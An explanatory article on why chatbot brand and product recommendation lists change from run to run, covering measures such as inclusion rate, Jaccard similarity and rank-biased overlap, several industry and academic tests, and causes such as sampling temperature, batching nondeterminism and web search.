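# Run-to-run instability of brand and option lists produced by chatbots

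## What does it mean for a chatbot's list to be unstable?

When people ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude which headphones, insurance or accounting software to buy, they usually get a short list of brands. The reply often changes when someone asks the same question again. Vikati and Ong give an example in *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing*, from tests by their firm, Amplifying. ChatGPT recommended Bank of America's Travel Rewards card when asked for the best travel credit card without a fee. Hours later, it answered the same question with Chase's Freedom Unlimited, and after that with Bilt's Mastercard.

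A whole list leaves more room for change than a single top pick. Take two invented answers to one question about wireless headphones:

- Run 1: Sony, Bose, Sennheiser, Apple, JBL
- Run 2: Bose, Sony, Apple, Audio-Technica, Beats

A run is a question asked once in a fresh conversation, together with its answer. In the two runs compared here, three brands appear in both answers and four appear in only one. Sennheiser appears only in the first, so a reader who saw just the second answer would conclude that the chatbot doesn't recommend it.

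### One answer is one draw

A chatbot composes a new list each time someone asks, partly by chance, and outsiders can't inspect a catalogue of the brands it might name. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a recommendation as a probability distribution over possible lists, and each answer as one draw from it. Conventional search engines rank existing pages, and *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) points out that one query to such an engine often gives a fair snapshot of where a brand stands against its competitors.

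Under this view, each brand has an inclusion rate, the probability that a run names it. Malthouse and colleagues call this probability Brand Recommendation Probability, while companies that sell tracking tools call the observed share of runs "visibility percentage". If $n$ runs of a question name a brand $m$ times, the estimate of its inclusion rate is $m/n$. If Sennheiser's true rate is 0.6, about 60 runs in 100 will name it, but an estimate from a single run can only be 0 or 1.

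In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026), who is affiliated with the tracking company Rankfor.AI, compares each run to the roll of a die. One roll shows a single face, and only many rolls show whether the die is fair. The comparison holds only up to a point, because a die has six known faces, whereas nobody outside the chatbot's company knows every brand it could produce. A brand the chatbot very rarely lists may not appear in dozens of runs.

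If two runs are independent, the probability that only one of them lists a brand with inclusion rate $r$ is $2r(1-r)$. For Sennheiser, with a rate of 0.6, that is 0.48. A marketing manager who checks once before a campaign and once after it therefore has nearly an even chance of seeing the brand appear or disappear even if its rate has not changed. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, makes the same criticism of reports on the websites that chatbots cite. Such a report may give one site 12% of citations and another 8%, based on a single batch of questions. Its readers conclude that the first site is more visible, though both figures are random variables.

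The inclusion rates of all brands also add up to the average length of the list, so one brand's rate can rise only if another's falls or the lists get longer. Because lists are short, most of the brands a chatbot can name are usually left out. For example, if answers name five brands on average and twenty brands appear at one time or another, at least eleven of the twenty must be missing from most answers.

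Variation between runs is not necessarily an error. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) note in *Ask Again* that a chatbot's answers can vary because it is rotating through several valid options, and that it can also give the same wrong answer every time.

### Which brands, in what order, and how many

A chatbot's list can change in different ways. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, which covers a test by the companies SparkToro and Gumshoe.ai, distinguishes changes in the brands named, their order and the number of items. In the headphone example, the brands and their order change, but the length stays at five.

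A list's order can change while its brands stay the same, but a change in length also changes which brands are on it. According to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*, some answers in the same test named two or three options and others ten or more. Even if every brand on a list of three also appears on a list of ten, the longer list has seven brands that the shorter one lacks.

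Busch-Geertsema and colleagues describe two ways an answer can change when a question is repeated. The system may keep nearly the same items but change which one comes first, or it may replace most of the list. A change in first place matters a good deal to a brand that hopes to come first. But only a change in which brands appear affects whether a chatbot leaves a brand out, so a measure that also counts changes in order can mislead on that question.

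### Measures that compare two lists

The strictest measure is exact match, which requires two runs to name the same set of brands. The ordered version also requires the same sequence. The headphone answers fail both tests, as would two lists of ten that share only nine brands. With more than two runs, an auditor can compare every pair, and the share of pairs that match is the exact-match rate. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs for $n$ runs, so 50 runs of one question yield 1,225 comparisons.

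Jaccard similarity does give partial credit. It divides the number of brands that two lists share by the number of different brands in both together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The headphone lists contain seven different brands between them and share three (Sony, Bose and Apple), so $J = 3/7$, or 0.43. The score ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for lists with the same brands, regardless of order.

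A Jaccard score is lower than many readers expect because the brand that leaves a list and the brand that replaces it both enlarge the denominator. Three of the five brands in run 1 (60%) return in run 2, but the Jaccard score is 3/7, or 0.43. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) converts a Jaccard score into the share of brands that recur with $2J/(1+J)$, which holds for lists of equal length and gives 0.6 here. Some trackers publish that share, which is the higher figure. Detailed's *AI Search Response Consistency*, a live tracking page, reports 70% "brand consistency" when seven brands from one answer recur in another answer of ten. If both answers hold ten brands, their Jaccard score is 7/13, or 0.54, which is 16 points lower for the same pair of answers.

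To take account of order, several researchers use rank-biased overlap. It goes down both lists together and asks at each depth $d$ what share of the top $d$ items the lists have in common, a quantity called the agreement $A_d$. It then averages these shares with weights that shrink towards the bottom:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

The parameter $p$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value puts more weight on the top of the list. For the headphone lists, the agreement is 0 at depth one, where one list has Sony and the other has Bose. It is 1 at depth two, then 2/3, 3/4 and 3/5 at depths three, four and five.

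Researchers must choose how to treat ranks after the fifth item, where the lists end. Schulte and colleagues set $p$ at 0.9 and count nothing past the end of the shorter list, which gives the headphone pair 0.24. Under that rule, even two identical lists of five score only 0.41. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues set $p$ at 0.7 and extrapolate, in effect assuming that agreement would continue beyond the end of the lists, which gives the same pair 0.53. A reader who compared the two studies' figures without knowing this would see a large difference in stability where there may be none. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues also use a much simpler measure, rank-one agreement, which is 1 if both lists begin with the same item and 0 if they don't, as with the headphone lists.

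Chatbots sometimes reply with general advice or a question and name no brand, so empty lists need a scoring rule too. Both studies score a pair as 0 when only one list is empty. When both are empty, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues count perfect agreement, while Schulte and colleagues drop the pair, reasoning that it gives no information about which brands recur. If five of ten runs name no brands and the other five name the same brands, the average Jaccard similarity is 0.44 under the first rule and 0.29 under the second.

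### Measures that follow one brand

The measures above describe whole lists, but an audit, a planned test of what a chatbot names and leaves out, usually concerns a particular brand. The natural measure for a brand is its inclusion rate. Mean reciprocal rank also takes the brand's position into account. A brand scores 1 in a run that puts it first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and 0 if the run doesn't name it, and its mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores over all runs. The two headphone runs give the following values, with Philips included as an example of a brand that neither run named.

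| Brand | Position in run 1 | Position in run 2 | Inclusion rate | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Bose | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Apple | 4 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.29 |
| Sennheiser | 3 | absent | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Audio-Technica | absent | 4 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| JBL | 5 | absent | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Beats | absent | 5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Philips | absent | absent | 0 | 0 |

Two runs are far too few to estimate either quantity, so the table only shows how to calculate them. Philips has a row because someone thought to look for it. A table built from the answers alone would have left it out, which is why Malthouse and colleagues insist on listing the competing brands independently of what the models return.

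Mean reciprocal rank distinguishes Sony from Apple where the inclusion rate can't. But it combines how often a brand appears with how high it ranks, which an auditor may want to measure separately. A brand that comes second in every run scores 0.5, and so does one that comes first in half the runs and is absent from the rest, though their inclusion rates are 1.0 and 0.5. A cut-off can also hide a brand. Malthouse and colleagues count only the first $k$ recommendations, with $k$ set to five in their experiment, so a brand that always came seventh would have an inclusion rate of zero.

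### Runs, wordings, models and dates

A brand's inclusion rate is specific to the prompt wording, model, date and settings used. Run-to-run variation, strictly speaking, is the variation that remains when an auditor holds all of these fixed.

Keeping conditions fixed between runs takes some care. Malthouse and colleagues sent every request through the model makers' programming interfaces as a new session, with no conversation history, user information or web search. In ordinary use, OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* explains, product results depend on the query and on context such as Memory (what ChatGPT has retained about the user) and Custom instructions. Two people who type the same words may therefore be submitting different requests, so a difference between their lists may not be due only to run-to-run variation.

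The wording of the question can also vary. Jack and colleagues, who work at Unusual, a company in the same trade, distinguish cosmetic changes from those that add a constraint. Changing "best CRM" (customer relationship management software) to "top CRM" is cosmetic, since both plausibly express the same need. Asking for a CRM for a software start-up with under 50 staff adds a constraint, and a sensible adviser might well answer with different brands. Deciding which changes are cosmetic takes judgement, and two auditors could disagree.

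Different models give different lists, and one model's lists change over time as its maker updates it or as the web pages it searches change. To separate changes over time from random variation, Schulte and colleagues collected answers daily over several weeks and separately repeated the same questions in quick succession, comparing only repeats made within 24 hours of each other. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) adds the persona, a description of the person asking, as another condition that can change the list.

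Żatuchin expresses the total variance of a score, such as the number of brands in an answer, as a sum of parts due to sampling, wording, the model, version and time, and interactions among these (a change of language, for example, may affect one model more than another). Only the sampling part shrinks when an auditor repeats the same question more often. A thousand runs of one wording on one afternoon therefore give a precise inclusion rate only for that wording at that time.

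The same logic tells an auditor how to compare two chatbots. Finding that their lists differ is not enough, since each one's lists also differ from its own. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues subtract the similarity between engines A and B from the average similarity within each:

$$P_{AB} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{s}_{AA} + \bar{s}_{BB}) - \bar{s}_{AB}$$

If two runs of engine A have an average similarity score of 0.7, two runs of engine B score 0.6, and a run of A compared with a run of B scores 0.5, the penalty for switching engines is 0.15. This is the average of the two same-engine scores (0.65) minus the cross-engine score (0.5). A penalty of zero would mean that switching engines changes the list no more than asking the same engine again does. The same subtraction works for comparing prompt wordings or dates.

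### What a single missing brand can tell an auditor

Being left out of a chatbot's list matters to a company because, as Malthouse and colleagues observe, a shopper may never consider a brand that the chatbot omits, even one that fits the shopper's needs. Suppose an auditor asks a question once and the answer doesn't include Sennheiser. The chatbot may never name Sennheiser in reply to this question, which would count as systematic omission. Or Sennheiser's inclusion rate may be 0.6, and the auditor happened to get one of the 40% of runs that leave it out. The omission is 2.5 times as likely under the first explanation (a probability of 1 against 0.4), which is some evidence for it but too weak to convince anyone who has reason to doubt it.

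Mike Sonders, who founded a company that sells such tracking, calls a single spot-check "nearly meaningless" in Search Engine Land's *What repeated ChatGPT runs reveal about brand visibility*. That is slightly too strong for a brand that appears in almost all or almost none of the answers, because one answer will usually show which. But an auditor can't know beforehand whether a brand is like that, and can't tell from one answer.

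## How often do chatbots return the same list twice?

In the most widely reported test, chatbots almost never returned the same list twice. Rand Fishkin, co-founder of SparkToro, which sells audience research, ran the test with Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, which sells tracking of brands in AI answers. The two companies published it in January 2026. In November and December 2025, 600 volunteers put 12 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search, for a total of 2,961 runs. Each question got 60 to 100 runs per platform, according to Search Engine Journal. The Google answers came from AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, or from the conversational AI Mode when no overview appeared.

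The questions ranged from headphones and cancer hospitals to science fiction novels and Volvo dealerships in Los Angeles. One, which the marketing firm Momentic quotes in full, asked for the top chef's knives, by brand and model, for an amateur cook with less than $300 to spend. Volunteers pasted the same text every time and copied the answers into a form. Fishkin explains in SparkToro's webinar *Office Hours* (2026) that a colleague then made the names consistent, so that "Victorinox Pro" and "Victorinox Fibrox Pro" counted as one knife. In the brand counts, an answer with seven Wüsthof models counted as one mention of Wüsthof.

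The answers ranged from about two items to about twelve, and Google's lists of science fiction novels averaged more than ten. Fishkin complains that tracking tools often ask for "the top five", which he says real users don't do. Requiring five brands can make the lists barely change from run to run.

### What "1 in 100" counts

ChatGPT and Google's AI each returned the same set of brands less than 1% of the time, and the same brands in the same order less than 0.1% of the time. SparkToro's own sentence, which Momentic reproduces, is harder to interpret. It gives a chance of less than 1 in 100 that either tool, "if asked 100X", will return the same list "in any two responses".

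The figure of less than 1% could be the exact-match rate, which is the chance that two answers picked at random match. It could also mean that someone who asks 100 times has less than a 1% chance of finding any match among the 4,950 pairs of answers. That would require an exact-match rate of about 1 in 495,000 or lower. The SparkToro data could not have established a rate so low, since 2,961 runs spread over 12 questions and three platforms give only about 120,000 pairs.

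Fishkin's webinar supports the first reading. He tells his audience that they would have to ask Google's AI 124 times to get the same list twice, and 1,429 times to get it in the same order. Both numbers look like reciprocals of exact-match rates. For the set of brands, 1 divided by 124 is about 0.8%, and for the ordered list, 1 divided by 0.07% is about 1,429. Both rates agree with the percentages in the press.

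If any two answers have a 1 in 124 chance of matching exactly, and all possible lists are equally likely, fourteen answers are slightly more likely than not to include a repeated list, because they make 91 pairs. A user would therefore not usually have to ask 124 times to see a repeat. The same arithmetic gives a group of 23 people about an even chance that two of them share a birthday.

A rate of 0.8% can also be reconciled with Fishkin's statement that nearly every response is unique. Eighty runs of a question make 3,160 pairs, of which about 25 would match. Those matches could all come from a single list that appeared seven or eight times, while every other list was unique. Repeats could also be concentrated in a few of the twelve questions. Fishkin found many more repeats for the Volvo dealerships than for studio microphones or novels, though they were still uncommon.

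Claude was slightly more likely than the other two to return the same set of brands, but less likely to return it in the same order.

A very low exact-match rate doesn't require much instability in any particular brand. Suppose a chatbot names three leading brands in 90% of runs each and ten minor ones in 30% each, all independently. Its lists then average 5.7 brands. Two runs disagree about a brand with probability $2r(1-r)$, so they agree about a leading brand with probability 0.82 and about a minor one with probability 0.58. The probability of agreement on all thirteen is

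$$0.82^3 \times 0.58^{10} \approx 0.0024,$$

or about 1 in 420. The average Jaccard similarity of such lists would still be roughly 0.4. The minor brands account for nearly all the mismatches, since two runs agree about all three leaders 55% of the time.

### How often the leading names appeared

The inclusion rates in the SparkToro data look much steadier than the lists. City of Hope, a cancer hospital, appeared in 69 of ChatGPT's 71 answers about cancer care (97%). Smartsites, an agency, appeared in 85 of 95 Google answers (89%) to a question about marketing consultants for online shops. For some questions, no name appeared this often. The most frequently named men's fashion account, Adam Gallagher's, appeared in fewer than half of the answers.

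On average, the three most frequent names for a question each appeared in 64% of ChatGPT's answers, 73% of Claude's and 68% of Google's. The standard deviations were close to 20 percentage points, so results varied much more between questions than between platforms. The averages are slightly too high because SparkToro picked the top three after counting, which favors names that appeared more often by chance.

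Fishkin attributes the differences between questions mainly to the number of options a chatbot has to choose from. Amazon's and Google's cloud services appeared in almost every answer about cloud computing for start-ups, a field with few providers. The question about science fiction produced more than 200 different novels. MediaPost's *AI Brand Recommendations* reports his view that the number of options may matter more than a brand's prominence or the choice of model. This explanation is plausible but untested, because there were only 12 questions and they also differed in many other ways.

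The Volvo question is unusual because all the right answers are known. Fishkin counted eleven dealerships in greater Los Angeles that sell Volvos. Across all their responses, the three platforms named nine of them.

Fishkin's data also show that a hospital's rank in one answer is a poor guide to its rank in the next, because City of Hope came first in only about a third of the answers that named it. That finding is weaker than his conclusion that position in a list is random and that trackers should ignore it. If the order were purely random, a hospital would come first that often only in lists of about three entries, and less often in longer ones.

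### When people wrote their own questions

Real users word the same request differently. In a second experiment, SparkToro asked its panel to write the question they would put to a chatbot if they were looking for headphones as a gift for a relative who travels. The panel wrote 142 different questions. The average similarity across all pairs was 0.081, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning.

Fishkin explains the scale with recipes. Tacos and banana bread score about 0.05, two different chicken dishes with lemon and garlic score 0.18, and anything above 0.5 is probably the same dish with small changes. He likens the questions to kung pao chicken and peanut butter, which makes them sound less alike than they were, since everybody wanted headphones for a traveller. In SparkToro's *Why Everyone Prompts AI Differently (Even When They Want the Same Thing)* (2026), his colleague Amanda Natividad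 more plausibly takes the score as evidence that people expressed the same need in very different words.

Gumshoe then ran all 142 questions through seven families of AI models and collected 994 answers. Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of them. Fishkin says the inclusion rates looked almost exactly like those from running any one of the questions a hundred times. He had expected the variety of wordings to show that tracking was worthless.

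The 994 answers can't fully support that comparison. The total is exactly 142 times seven, which suggests that each model family answered each question once. An inclusion rate of 77% over the whole pool could mean that a brand has about a 77% chance of appearing under every wording, or that it always appears under some wordings and never under others. One answer per wording and model isn't enough to distinguish these cases, and the pool also mixes seven model families. The experiment does show that four brands remained common across 142 wordings of one need.

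The stability also depended on the user's need staying the same. According to Search Engine Land, the set of brands changed when the questions were about headphones for gaming or podcasting. SparkToro repeated the exercise with a different task, which was to find a brand design agency for a friend's coffee shop. The prompts again varied widely in wording, but inclusion rates were much lower on every model. Fishkin points out that the United States has perhaps tens of thousands of such agencies, whereas only about 20 or 25 headphone brands came up.

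### Chance mixed with personal settings

SparkToro had the volunteers in the main test use their own accounts and settings, to capture what people see in ordinary use. The differences between lists therefore reflect location, chat history, subscription and date as well as chance.

The 600 volunteers supplied 2,961 answers, or about five each, so it is hard to separate one person's repeat runs from runs by different people. Even if every volunteer had used all five on one question and one platform, about 95% of the pairs for that question would still compare answers from two different people. The exact-match rate of under 1% therefore mostly reflects how often two people who ask the same thing get the same list. One person who asks twice on the same afternoon might see more repeats.

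SparkToro's test can't show whether personalisation drives AI answers, although Search Engine Land presented it as the first to quantify that claim. To measure personalisation, SparkToro would have had to compare the differences between people's answers with the differences one person sees when asking again.

The mixture may be the right thing to measure for a company that wants to know what its customers see, but it is less useful for an auditor who wants to know how much of the variation would disappear with more runs under fixed conditions. A follow-up in Search Engine Land focused on ChatGPT and ran 12 questions 100 times each.

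The SparkToro report was not peer-reviewed, and Communicate Online's *AI brand recommendations vary, marketers warned on tracking tools* adds that neither author is a data scientist. Fishkin calls himself a "stats amateur" and credits a doctoral student in mathematics, whom Gumshoe brought in, with help on the calculations. Both companies also have a commercial interest. Gumshoe sells inclusion rates, so it benefits from the conclusion that rankings are meaningless but inclusion rates are useful. By the time of the webinar, SparkToro had a new feature that suggests questions for customers to load into a tracking tool. However, Fishkin disclosed the partnership and said he expected tracking to prove "pointless", and the team published its raw data.

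### The Amplifying test

An earlier test, by Vikati and Ong in 2025, kept more conditions fixed. They wrote four questions for each of 33 product categories, two phrased like searches ("best laptop under 1000") and two conversational. They asked ChatGPT and Google AI Mode each of the 132 questions three times, using a Chrome browser with an IP address in the San Francisco Bay Area, and collected 792 answers.

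ChatGPT's average Jaccard similarity was 27.8%. Every category had four wordings, but this figure almost certainly compares answers to identical questions, not reworded ones. On its results dashboard, Amplifying defines "within-model consistency" as the Jaccard similarity between answers to exactly the same question, and it has a separate measure that pools all four wordings of a category. Vikati and Ong report the 27.8% together with a result for "repeated query scenarios", which matches the first definition.

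Only 16 of ChatGPT's 132 repeated questions (12.1%) showed high consistency, which Amplifying defines as an overlap of at least 50%. That threshold is stricter than it sounds because the lists were so short. The 792 answers contained a little over 1,600 recommendations, or about two each. If two lists have two products each, their Jaccard similarity can only be 0, 1/3 or 1, so they pass the threshold only if they name the same two products.

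Amplifying also compared products, whereas SparkToro compared brands. Its matching ignored capitalization, but it would count two different Sony headphones as a disagreement even though both answers recommend Sony. If ChatGPT's answers ever switched between models of one brand, its brand recommendations were at least somewhat more consistent than the 27.8% suggests.

The score was 14.4% when ChatGPT searched the web and 31.2% when it answered from its training data alone. Vikati and Ong report that ChatGPT answered 64.1% of questions without a search. Weighting the two scores by that share gives about 25%, not 27.8%, so the share and the scores probably count different units. One may count single answers and the other pairs. This discrepancy is too small to explain the gap between the two scores, but ChatGPT decided when to search, and the questions that led to a search may have been harder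 to answer consistently.

Google AI Mode was steadier than ChatGPT. Amplifying also claims that the two systems agree with each other more than ChatGPT agrees with itself, but its figures don't establish this because they come from different measures. The 47% agreement between the systems covers only the top recommendation, while ChatGPT's 27.8% agreement with itself covers the whole list. Two answers that each list two products and share only the first would agree completely by the first measure but score 1/3 by the second.

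### Replications in 2026

Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, the closest academic replication. They took 117 questions about physical products from public collections of real chatbot conversations and submitted each one verbatim, spelling mistakes included, three times to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites and to Google Search. The median gap between repeats was about two hours.

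For the two chatbots, the researchers logged out, used a fresh browser profile for every request, set the same language and time zone, and sent all requests from addresses in the Netherlands. This removed the personal settings and chat histories that affected the results of SparkToro's volunteers. If those had been the main source of variation, the lists should have become much steadier.

The systems did not return the same list twice. The average Jaccard similarity between repeats was 0.178 for ChatGPT, 0.287 for Gemini and 0.421 for Google's AI Overviews. ChatGPT's similarity to its own earlier answers was not significantly different from its similarity to AI Overviews, so a shopper who asked ChatGPT again would, on average, see about as much change as one who switched to AI Overviews. But Gemini and AI Overviews each matched their own earlier answers better than they matched another system's.

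Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that all these scores are lower bounds. They didn't standardise product names, so "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" counted as different products. They also used a language model to extract the products from each answer, and any inconsistency in the extraction would look like inconsistency in the chatbot. The figure for AI Overviews covers only the 134 of 351 searches for which they could recover an overview. Google may show overviews more often for some kinds of question, so a direct comparison with the chatbots is uncertain.

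Other features of the answers changed less than the products did. A system named a product in some repeats and none in others for only 11% to 13% of questions. Whether an answer called something "the best" changed more often, for 27% to 40% of questions.

Two other studies from 2026 found much steadier lists. In one of them, *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), Jack and colleagues ran each question 30 times and averaged the similarity over all 435 pairs of runs. For runs within a single day, the Jaccard similarity was 0.50 to 0.61, depending on the model set-up. Between different providers, it was 0.35. In these data, changing the provider altered the list clearly more than repeating the question did, unlike in the ChatGPT results from the Netherlands.

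*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), a study of several industries, reports a similarity of 0.79 to 0.84 between the brand sets from its five runs. This figure may not be comparable with the others. It comes from a robustness check that splits the runs into groups of three and two. If the check pools the brands within each group before comparing them, a brand missing from one answer can still match through another answer in the same group. The study also calculates shares for fifty brands, and if the sets contain only those, differences in other brands can't lower the score.

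The table shows each study's average similarity between lists returned for the same question. The last column converts that similarity to the share of items that recur, assuming both lists are the same length.

| Study | System | Items compared | Runs per question | Jaccard similarity | Share that recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vikati and Ong | ChatGPT | Products | 3 | 0.28 | 44% |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | ChatGPT | Products | 3 | 0.18 | 30% |
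| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Gemini | Products | 3 | 0.29 | 45% |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | AI Overviews | Products | 3 | 0.42 | 59% |
| Jack and colleagues | Four model set-ups | Brands | 30 | 0.50–0.61 | 67–76% |
| *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* | Several models | Brands | 5 | 0.79–0.84 | 88–91% |

The studies that compare products have the lowest scores, and some of the gap is probably due to comparing products instead of brands. If one answer recommends Sony's WH-1000XM5 and Bose's QuietComfort Ultra, and the next recommends Sony's WH-1000XM6 and the same Bose, the Jaccard similarity is 1/3 for products and 1 for brands. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains, because the studies also used different questions, models and means of access.

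SparkToro's exact-match rate is consistent with even the steadier of these results, because changing one brand in a list of ten rules out an exact match but still leaves a Jaccard similarity of 0.82. For ordinary use of ChatGPT, the most relevant scores are the two from its consumer product, 0.28 in 2025 and 0.18 in September 2026. The two teams asked different questions from different countries, and neither fully standardised product names, so the lower 2026 score is not evidence that ChatGPT has become less stable.

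## Why does the same question produce different lists?

Personal settings can't fully explain the variation, since the lists in the test from the Netherlands changed even without them. Some of the variation arises when the language model selects words, and some comes from differences in the text it processes before generating its answer.

### Random choice of words

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and, in ordinary use, draws the next token at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the usual formula for the conversion, called a temperature-scaled softmax:

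$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the model is about to name its first brand and only three are possible, each a single token, with scores of 2 for brand A, 1.5 for B and 1 for C.

| Temperature | A comes first | B comes first | C comes first | Two runs start with the same brand | C appears in a list of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
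| 0.3 | 82% | 15% | 3% | 69% | 16% |
| 1 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 39% | 46% |
| 2 | 42% | 33% | 25% | 35% | 56% |

The scores are the same in every row. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between them, and a high one flattens them.

Many systems also use nucleus sampling, or top-p, which removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $p$, and rescales them to total 100%. With $p$ at 0.8 and a temperature of 1, A and B together reach 81%, so C can't come first, and A's chance rises to 62%. At a temperature of 0.3, A reaches the threshold alone, so it comes first in every list.

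C could still come second, because the model calculates new probabilities after each token, and the tokens already written affect them. The last column of the table assumes the simplest case, without nucleus sampling, in which naming a brand only rules it out for the next place. At a temperature of 1, C has a 38% chance of coming second if A comes first and a 27% chance if B does. A real model recalculates every score, so its first pick can have a much larger effect. A headphone list that opens with a maker of studio equipment may well continue with other makers of it. Words before the first brand also affect the list, since an answer that begins "here are three" will probably be shorter than one that begins "here are ten".

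Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for more runs. It makes the lists steadier, but it also cuts the share of two-item lists that include C from 46% to 16%. An auditor who lowered the temperature to reduce noise could blame the chatbot for an omission that the setting caused.

Auditors often can't choose the temperature. The ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity websites have no temperature setting, according to Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, and GPT-5.2 doesn't accept one even through OpenAI's programming interface (API). Where there is a setting, an auditor can keep it fixed but needs to record it. In a correction to *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin reports that the records for one set of answers list a temperature of 0.3 in one place and 0.7 in another, with no way to tell which is right. With the scores above, A would come first in 82% of lists at 0.3 and 58% at 0.7.

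*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that a higher temperature made the text of answers vary more in most of the AI search engines that let users change the setting. This result is about wording, but it is fairly safe to infer from the formula that a higher temperature also makes brand lists vary more.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

At a temperature of exactly 0, the formula would divide by zero, so software usually just picks the highest-scoring token every time. Identical questions should then get identical answers, but they often don't.

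Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but canceling the two large numbers first leaves 0.1. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The same question can therefore produce slightly different scores for the possible next words on two occasions.

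Such tiny differences change the chosen token only when two candidates are almost tied. But once two runs have diverged by one token, everything after it can differ.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and further differences followed. When the researchers switched to calculations that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

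The second half of that experiment makes the explanation convincing, because removing the suspected cause removed the variation. But the experiment doesn't show how much brand lists would vary. The 80 answers were biographies of about 1,000 tokens, and a single changed word made an answer count as different. A chatbot could word its advice differently each time and still recommend the same brands.

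Rounding also shifts the probabilities at higher temperatures (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026), but its effect there is probably small compared with that of the random draw.

People who run an open model on their own machines can remove this cause. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that does this in SGLang, a program for running language models, with an average slowdown of about 34%. The mode also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, so an auditor can reproduce an answer even above temperature 0. A fixed seed helps an auditor check someone else's result, but it can't be used to estimate an inclusion rate because every run gives the same answer.

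Customers of a commercial service rarely have this option. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the hardware is often beyond a user's control, and Hydari and Iqbal say that setting a seed usually can't remove the effects of batching on these services. An auditor of ChatGPT or Gemini can only average over these effects across repeated runs.

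### Different searches, different pages

When a chatbot searches the web, the model writes one or more search queries and receives pages. The text of those pages affects the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, so a brand mentioned there may become more likely to appear in the answer. If two runs use different queries, or the search engine returns different pages for the same query, the model bases its answers on different text.

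In *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), Monaco, Lenti and Pierri asked three models 80 Italian consumer questions through APIs, with web search on and off. They ran each question ten times under each set of conditions, for 19,200 answers in total. With search available, Perplexity's Sonar searched every time and GPT-5.5 in 98% of runs, but Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 44%. Gemini may have searched for some questions and not others, or it may have switched between runs of the same question, which would add another source of variation.

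Monaco and colleagues then compared pairs of answers to the same question. Answers with more similar search queries also named more similar brands. For GPT-5.5, brand similarity rose with query similarity almost as steeply as source similarity did. The relationship between queries and brands held even after the researchers removed brand names from the queries. Nearly all brand mentions matched a name in at least one of the returned sources (95.5% for GPT-5.5 and 97.3% for Perplexity).

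This evidence fits the idea that answers draw brands from searches, but brands from the model's training can also shape its searches. In travel questions, 45% of the mentioned brands in the most popular fifth already appeared in GPT-5.5's first search, compared with 8% in insurance. The model writes that search before it retrieves any pages, so those names came from its training, and the search then turned up pages about them. The pairs of answers also seem to include answers to people with different descriptions, which could change both the queries and the suitable brands.

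Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found a weaker connection between changes in searches and changes in lists on the chatbots' public websites. In July 2026 they put 200 questions, 40 of them about products, to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity without logging in. They ran each question 50 times per chatbot for each of two countries, Germany and the United States. ChatGPT's lists had an average rank-biased overlap of 0.73. Among pairs of ChatGPT answers that used the same search query and cited the same websites, the average was 0.82, still well short of the 1 that identical lists would score. Perplexity used the same query in all 50 runs for 298 of its 400 combinations of question and country, while ChatGPT did so for only two. Perplexity's lists were still slightly less steady than ChatGPT's, which suggests that changing queries did not cause most of the instability.

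The remaining differences aren't necessarily due to sampling, because two runs that cite the same websites may have drawn on different pages. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that searches through OpenAI's API returned about 37 pages per answer, of which the answer cited about three. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues therefore say that they can't separate the effects of search, writing and routing.

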